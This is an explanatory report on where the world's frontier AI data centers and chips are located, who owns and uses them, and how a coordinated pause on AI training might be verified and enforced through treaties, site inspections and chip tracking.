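# Where frontier AI compute is located and whether a coordinated pause could be enforced

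## What a pause on AI training would have to control

A pause on AI training is an agreed, temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated limit. Its proponents want time to deal with dangers they expect from more capable systems. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) name loss of human control, misuse for bioweapons or cyberattacks, war between states racing for an advantage, and an extreme concentration of power. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that argues for a worldwide halt. A pause means little unless somebody can check that the parties keep to it and can stop those who do not. Most schemes for this begin with AI data centers, which are buildings, or groups of nearby buildings with a common owner or operator, that house the specialized chips companies use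 to train and run their models.

### Chips, training and inference

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running enormous quantities of text and other data through AI chips, which adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. After this long first round, called pre-training, developers also do post-training, further rounds of training that make the model more useful or more capable, usually with less compute. Compute here means the capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation they perform. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips calculate answers for a user or a program without changing the weights.

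Engineers measure that calculation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The largest known run in the figures of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so newer models may well have taken more.

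Companies use many makes of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into one unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" refers to the low-precision numbers that most frontier training uses. "Dense" means the figure excludes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed on Nvidia's data sheets but does not apply to most real work.

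These numbers are why the buildings are so large. One H100 running at its theoretical peak would need about 8,000 years for a run as large as Grok 4's. A hundred thousand of them would need 29 days at that speed, or about ten weeks at 40 percent of it, which is plausible for a large run. Developers can also train for longer instead of adding chips, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a longer run delays the move to better methods and newer chips, and Epoch thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and the growth that doesn't come from longer runs has to come from more and faster chips.

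The chips also cannot work separately. Each calculates its share of an update and swaps results with the others before the next step, so a slow chip holds up the rest. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips at Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, spread across several buildings, joined by miles of fiber and working as one machine. Meta plans about a million. A problem on a single server can slow or stop the whole job. While training its Muse Wonder models, Meta had about one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours, which on a run of 100,000 chips would mean one about every half hour. Keeping such a machine running is hard even on one campus. Proposals for a pause rely heavily on the fact that developers have so far trained their largest models at very large, tightly connected sites.

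Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. Running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), and the next copy can run somewhere else. Together, though, the copies use a lot of compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Older estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, which cover all AI work and not just frontier models, put inference's share at 60 to 90 percent. A ban on large training runs would therefore leave a great deal of lawful work for the chips.

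Most hardware that runs AI can also train it, because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a government says it is using its chips only for inference, other governments need a way to verify that, as MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out. Some companies sell chips specialized for inference, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that owners could use some of these for training without significant effort. They estimated that chips too inefficient at training to raise suspicion were one to four years away.

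### From chips to megawatts

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a building's power lines and cooling equipment are visible from outside, so power is the usual basis for estimating how much compute the building holds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, uses a round figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, as much power as some 8,000 average American homes draw.

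The figure is very rough. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings 10,000 real H100s to about 14.5 MW of IT power (the electrical capacity available to the computers alone). Cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 40 percent at peak. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computation. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimates is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, or 11 MW for every 10,000. The rule of thumb therefore holds within a factor of two, but it changes over time because a building with the same power supply can hold more compute with each generation of chips.

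### A cap, a pause and an emergency shutdown

Public argument often runs together three instruments that ask for quite different things.

| Instrument | What must stop | What may continue | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Any run above the limit | Smaller runs and all inference | Before the run starts or while it is under way: weeks |
| Pause of months or years | Training above a limit set low enough to hold back new frontier models, and perhaps post-training of existing ones | Inference with existing models and small training runs, both under monitoring | Slow to negotiate, then in force without a gap for the whole period |
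| Emergency shutdown | Everything at the named data centers, inference included | Work at all other sites | Hours or days |

A cap depends on a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which an activity is banned, licensed or monitored. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used thresholds only to require reporting. Developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report any computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Among proposals that go further and prohibit development, *Taking control* (2023) called for a worldwide ban above a certain amount of compute, except inside a single international body. It would have left most other AI work largely unrestricted.

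A cap on the size of training runs would not limit the size of the sites that carry them out. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Under a cap set at GPT-4's size, such a site could train models continuously, provided no single run exceeded it. An inspector would have to tell many small runs from one big one, which nobody can do by looking at the building or its electricity bill.

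A pause also needs a threshold, but it is meant to stop the frontier from moving, and limiting new training runs may not achieve that because companies can keep improving models they already have. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government may need, and note that limits on training matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous system. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for a global moratorium on dangerous AI that could last decades. Over that time, inspectors would have to keep their access through changes of government, trade disputes and possibly wars.

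In an emergency, the order to stop has to reach the company that runs the data center before the damage is done, and there is no time to sort harmless work from harmful. Inference must stop as well as training, because the danger may come from a finished model that is already running. Britain has debated such a power. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar measure, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

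The UK government rejected the idea in September 2026. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available abroad or if others developed them there. This is a good objection to one country acting alone against a model that runs in many countries, but it is much weaker when the dangerous system is in a British data center, or when the countries that host most of the world's compute have the same power.

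Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects worldwide. They want governments to build it before anyone decides to use it. In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", governments first respond to an acute emergency and then set up a lasting system to monitor compute. They would still need that monitoring because being able to contact every operator in an emergency would not let them know what the chips are computing once they are switched back on.

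### Why the rules aim at chips, and why location matters

AI depends on chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing the chips. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a lot of power. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip occupied by one user is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms can make the most advanced chips.

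Code and trained models have none of these properties. Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not delete the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

The same paper describes three limits to controlling AI through compute. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run in it. A fourth limit is that control over chips is least effective against a finished model that has leaked, since a few dozen chips are enough to run a copy.

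The physical location of AI chips does much to determine which state can control their use. Under the *territorial principle* of international law, a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct on its own territory. The host state, the country where a data center stands, can send inspectors, send police if the operator refuses to admit them, and have the power cut. Its courts hear the operator's appeal. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore expect states that host AI compute to be better placed to impose their rules on AI than states that do not.

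Other governments may also have claims. Under the *nationality principle*, a state may regulate its own companies abroad, so an American firm's data center in another country can be subject to orders from two governments. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) caution in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a legal claim does not guarantee control. A government's ability to restrict the use of the chips depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

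### Three tasks for any enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. From it they derive three tasks:

1. Keep new chips inside the monitored system, by following each one from the factory to a site that inspectors watch.
2. Find the existing chips outside the system, which their owners have not declared.
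3. Stop the monitored sites from breaking the rule.

These tasks depend on one another. If no new chip escapes tracking, inspectors need to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. If that search fails, they can monitor only the compute that the parties choose to show them, however good their instruments are. At declared sites, permitted work could continue under inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Where doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and verifying that they stay off. Their last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which the operator can do by cutting power from a single point because the chips are housed together.

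How much each task matters depends on the instrument. An emergency shutdown requires an accurate list of sites and a way to cut their power, but almost no knowledge of what the chips are computing. Under a cap, the chips stay on, so most of the work is checking what declared sites do. A pause of several years requires all three tasks at once, while factories keep making chips and the compute needed for a dangerous model probably falls.

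Koopmanschap and Barten examine only whether the tasks are technically feasible. They leave open who would run the system and what should happen after it detects a violation. They also acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may stop an agreement before the technical ones do.

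## Where the largest AI data centers stand and who owns them

Anyone enforcing a pause would first need a list of sites. The best public one is a database that Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, building permits and company statements. In late November 2026, it listed 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overhead raise that to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand, although the sites typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their maximum. On November 18, when the list had 96 entries, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* showed 76 in operation and 20 under construction.

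### The largest sites

The five largest sites are all in the United States.

| Site | State | Owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
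| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The American sites in the database are concentrated in a few states, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

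In Epoch AI's data, the current run of records begins in August 2024, when the world's largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis, reached 100,000 the next month and 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle passed it in June 2025 with 300,000, and Colossus 2 now has nearly five times as many as New Carlisle had then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3 times a year), and the record for compute has doubled every seven (3.3 times a year). Compute has grown faster partly because chips have become more efficient. If this continues, a fixed limit in megawatts would allow more compute each year.

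On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. An order that reached every site on the list might miss more than half of the world's AI compute. The five largest data centers have 28 percent of the list's power. If they have a similar share of its compute, they hold roughly an eighth of the world's total, which is a large share for five sites but far too little to enforce a pause through them alone.

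Epoch's database misses some kinds of sites more than others. It mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it tends to leave out chips in older buildings. Many sites under 100 MW get little press, and together they may hold a significant amount of compute. The list also leans towards the United States, where local governments put permits online, although Epoch tries to offset this by accepting smaller sites abroad. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the database had just over 60 sites in July 2026, three of them Chinese. It had 86 by mid-September and 99 by late November. That is too many new data centers to have been built in four months, so most of the increase must come from Epoch searching more thoroughly. Epoch expects its power estimates for the sites it has found to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

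### National shares

The list leans towards American sites, so counting its entries is a poor way to estimate each country's share. The most quoted figures come from an older Epoch dataset of about 500 computing clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in that dataset in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve, repeats the American and Chinese shares and puts the European Union below 5 percent.

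The Chinese share is the least reliable of these numbers. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the dataset counts only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

A newer estimate by Epoch doesn't depend on finding buildings. It combines customs records with domestic production figures to calculate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The result, published in October 2026 and summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate counted known clusters and this one counts deliveries, so the difference between them doesn't show that China's share fell by a third. Both estimates place nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States.

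Synergy Research, a market research firm, gives a much lower American share of 54 percent. It measures the capacity of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of cloud and internet companies, regardless of what runs in them. Much of that capacity stores files, serves video or hosts ordinary business software, and has no AI chips. A separate count of all kinds of data centers gives a similar share. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026, China over 24 GW, the rest of Asia and the Pacific about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. The American share would be about half and the Chinese share a little over a fifth. China's share of the world's data center capacity is therefore twice its share of the world's AI chips. The chips are what matter for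 a pause, though the buildings and power lines show where more chips could be installed quickly.

### China's largest sites and its supply of chips

Epoch's most detailed study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026). It starts from satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings have room for 286 MW of computers, and three of them were running by August 2026. Only about three quarters of the racks in the area reportedly hold equipment, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW of IT power is in use.

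Images don't show which chips are inside, so the researchers inferred them from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated about 113,000 chips, nearly all Ascend 910Cs, each with about three quarters of the computing power of an H100. That makes 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch published the study, and is 5.5 percent of the latest figure.

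Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a VNET site at Bayin Ulanqab. All three would be about as large as the world's largest site was in late summer 2024. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

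Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's power but eighteen times its compute, because Horinger's Huawei chips do less computation per watt. Comparing the two sites by electricity alone would therefore be misleading. If an agreement limited sites by megawatts, a Chinese site like Horinger would get only about 40 percent of the compute of an American site with the same allowance, and China could reasonably object.

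Even sites this small matter for a pause. If Horinger's chips worked together at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in about three months. That speed is optimistic for Huawei's hardware, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Horinger's AI buildings stand in two separate zones. Still, a site with a twentieth of the leader's compute is probably close to being able to repeat a 2025 frontier run.

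China's shortage of compute begins with its supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much faster, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. US export controls restrict Huawei's purchases of it, and Chinese firms cannot yet make enough.

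China's developers are still planning large sites. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited by TechNode (2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would add roughly as much compute as Horinger has. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The whole project's planned capacity is about a gigawatt, but how soon the chips arrive depends on how many Huawei can make.

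Smuggling makes all these totals less certain. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 GW. If all of them were H100s, that would be about a million chips, which is above Epoch's median but within its range. Epoch's median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. That is a tenth of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by then, which is consistent with the 10 percent from the customs records.

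### Other countries, and clusters that do not exist yet

Outside the United States and China, there is little public information about working sites. Epoch's summary of its database mentions two in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru and DayOne Kempas. Europe has many ordinary data centers but few AI chips, and the largest French projects in Epoch's older cluster dataset, including a 1 GW campus, were plans for 2028. A 3 GW site in South Korea and a 1 GW site in India were also plans, which their backers had announced for 2028 and 2027 respectively.

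Some of the capacity in third countries serves Chinese companies. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that China's large internet companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that these companies rent from Western cloud providers.

Some rankings also count planned data centers, and so mistakenly place the United Arab Emirates second in the world for AI compute. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, credits the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the UAE with more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. These cannot be counts of working chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from the start of the boom to the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million were running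 by then, because chips take months to install.

The ranking almost certainly counts planned clusters along with built ones. Epoch's cluster dataset lists both and marks the status of each. Its three planned Saudi entries total 7.1 million H100-equivalents, which matches the ranking's figure for Saudi Arabia. Two planned entries for a campus in Abu Dhabi, due for completion in 2029 and 2030, are listed at 2.5 million and 20 million. Epoch estimated both from the announced power and the completion date, and marked them as very rough. The smaller project is part of the larger campus, so adding the two probably counts some of the capacity twice.

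The ranking also lists 188,000 chips for the UAE. To reach the total computing power it lists for the country, each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s. Nvidia's B300, one of the company's fastest chips in 2025, matches about two and a half.

The world total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold capacity doubles every nine months, and Nvidia alone should ship more in 2026 than all chipmakers had sold before. A ranking made today could correctly give a total well above 20 million. It would still need to leave out campuses due in 2029 or 2030, because inspectors can visit only sites that have been built.

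### Owners and users

Developers often don't own the chips their models run on, and counting compute by owner or by user gives different results from counting it by location.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. These figures measure ownership rather than location, so the 71 percent includes whatever the five companies own abroad. It excludes other American owners such as SpaceXAI, whose two Memphis sites held about another 3 percent. American companies therefore own somewhat more than 71 percent of the total, and some of it is probably in other countries. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, when Epoch AI first published its ownership data.

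China's share rises again if one counts all the compute its companies can use, wherever it is located. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips rented over the internet, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. Its 90 percent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| What is counted | United States | China |
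|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI chips delivered since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| AI compute that companies can use, rented chips included | No comparable figure | About 12% |
| Power of all data centers, end of 2026 | About 50% | About 22% |

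Even if China agreed to a pause and inspected every site on its territory, Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia or the United States unless those governments stopped them.

The five developers of the most capable models together probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta added perhaps 15 percent, though Epoch had to guess how those companies divide their chips between frontier models and everything else. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

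The rest went to smaller developers, to people running models that anyone can download, and to uses such as image generation, biology and robotics. A pause that bound only the five leading developers would not cover more than half of the world's AI chips. Few of those other users have a cluster comparable to a frontier developer's today, but many of the chips could train models, and a cloud company could rent them to somebody else.

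OpenAI and Anthropic may soon hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, because they have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In an example from Epoch, the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and such growth would require enormous amounts of money. If it happened, a pause would have to bind far fewer companies.

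OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and the contracts change quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its direct competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI kept ownership of both sites. Epoch often cannot tell from public information which developer uses a given site, or how much of it.

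## Three views on whether a pause could be enforced

Governments have never halted AI training worldwide, so arguments about enforcement rest on draft treaties, technical estimates and comparisons with arms control. Some researchers think governments could enforce a pause now if they wanted one. Others think enforcement would work only for computing above a certain scale, for a limited time and with preparation. Sceptics expect any treaty to fail, or think a halt is the wrong goal. Most of the detailed plans come from people who want a pause, while sceptics have mostly made their case in essays and debates.

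### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in which four MIRI researchers draft a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and that only political will is missing.

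The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would run the tracking and inspections, and either government could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues think both countries are essential because if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcement elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

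Each government must first locate every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a site it has declared to the technical body. It has 120 days after the treaty takes effect to do both. It must also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast links, or work together on the same job.

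Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the chip limit by accident. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty begins monitoring a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it bans one. Breaking the ban while staying just under the chip limit would therefore be impractical.

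Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would start with the biggest sites. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues expect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more to be registered on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, and those of 100 by day 100. They don't expect to reach clusters of 16 until the second year, long after the treaty's deadline.

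Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory until it was installed at a declared site, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would need approval for every transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The Council could limit yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

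The rules on training have three levels:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without asking anyone.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³.

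The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A limit this low requires inspectors to watch large sites continuously. At half its theoretical speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Colossus 2 would need about eleven minutes if all its chips worked on the same run. The draft therefore provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. If these methods cannot show that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must verify that they stay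 off. This rule means the plan could take effect with existing monitoring technology. Better technology would only allow more of the chips to stay on. Permanent on-site inspection has precedents, such as the two inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear power plant.

If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council approves unanimously, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum. As a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure, the draft allows what it calls protective actions, which can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The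 other parties promise not to retaliate. A state that wants to leave must first give a year's notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, because limits on chips alone would not stop progress in algorithms. They admit such bans are normally a bad idea. Their ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips.

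Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, they say, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, and inference would be much harder to monitor. They also think large secret government sites probably don't exist yet but may soon. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argued that if American companies instead raced ahead of China, their lead would give them only a couple of months to work on safety.

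Critics might also fear that a treaty with this much surveillance would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but think having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

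The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government that understood the threat would want to rush ahead, because superintelligence would kill that government's own people too. It points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies.

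### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method called Whole-Lab Inspection. It starts with the companies that use the chips, rather than with the chips themselves as MIRI's plan does. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centers. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, but could not change anything.

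Companies already collect most of this information. They save logs of experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. A company would mainly have to let inspectors read these records. Inspectors could use AI agents to search them for possible violations, then question the employees involved.

Inspectors inside a company could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips. The main concern in AI Frontiers is AI systems that design better AI systems with little human involvement. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also allow post-training that makes a model safer or better at medicine, and forbid post-training that makes it generally more capable.

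The article appeared about a week after more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Many people who favor a slowdown think it must wait for technology that can verify what chips are doing without revealing company secrets. They fear a government could fake the results by extracting keys from the hardware or flipping bits with a laser. AI Frontiers argues that such technology would be useful but unnecessary, because inspectors could look at the work itself.

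Inspections would expose each side's trade secrets to the other. The article argues that these secrets are already leaking. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and post breakthroughs on internal chat channels, and states can bribe or coerce staff or hack into the systems. A country that raced ahead would probably lose its advantage to spies anyway, so it would give up less by admitting inspectors than it might seem.

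A project outside the known companies would escape such inspectors. To find it, governments could make the main chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, compare the totals with the compute at declared projects, and check satellite images and electricity use. If either country refused all inspections, the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. AI Frontiers argues that inspections alone could support many years of delay while the two countries developed better methods. It cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

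### Enforcement above a certain scale

Koopmanschap and Barten accept much of MIRI's plan and treat its rules for declared sites as technically sufficient. They ask how small a site can get before enforcement stops working, which they call the enforcement breaking point. This matters because the limit has to come down as algorithms improve, and more people can break a lower limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect two of the three enforcement tasks to hold up well. Inspectors at declared sites monitor every chip, so lowering the limit makes their work more expensive but still feasible. Governments can also keep track of new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.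 If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Secret factories might become practical if much simpler chips were enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider that unlikely in the coming years.

The weak point is finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that the chances fall sharply for smaller sites. Enforcement therefore works as long as a dangerous model requires a large site. In the eight proposals they reviewed, most of the attention went to monitoring declared sites, and less to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

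Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe what governments would have to prepare. One of the other contributors, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. Their "Compute Pause Button" would stop training runs above a limit, with 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, and it has three parts:

- Controls in the hardware would make an illegal run fail. Chips could stop after a set amount of calculation, need a license to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips.
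- A tracking system would record where chips are and who uses them. Sellers would have to verify the identity of their customers, as banks do.
- Laws would limit exports and production and give officials the authority to enforce the other two parts.

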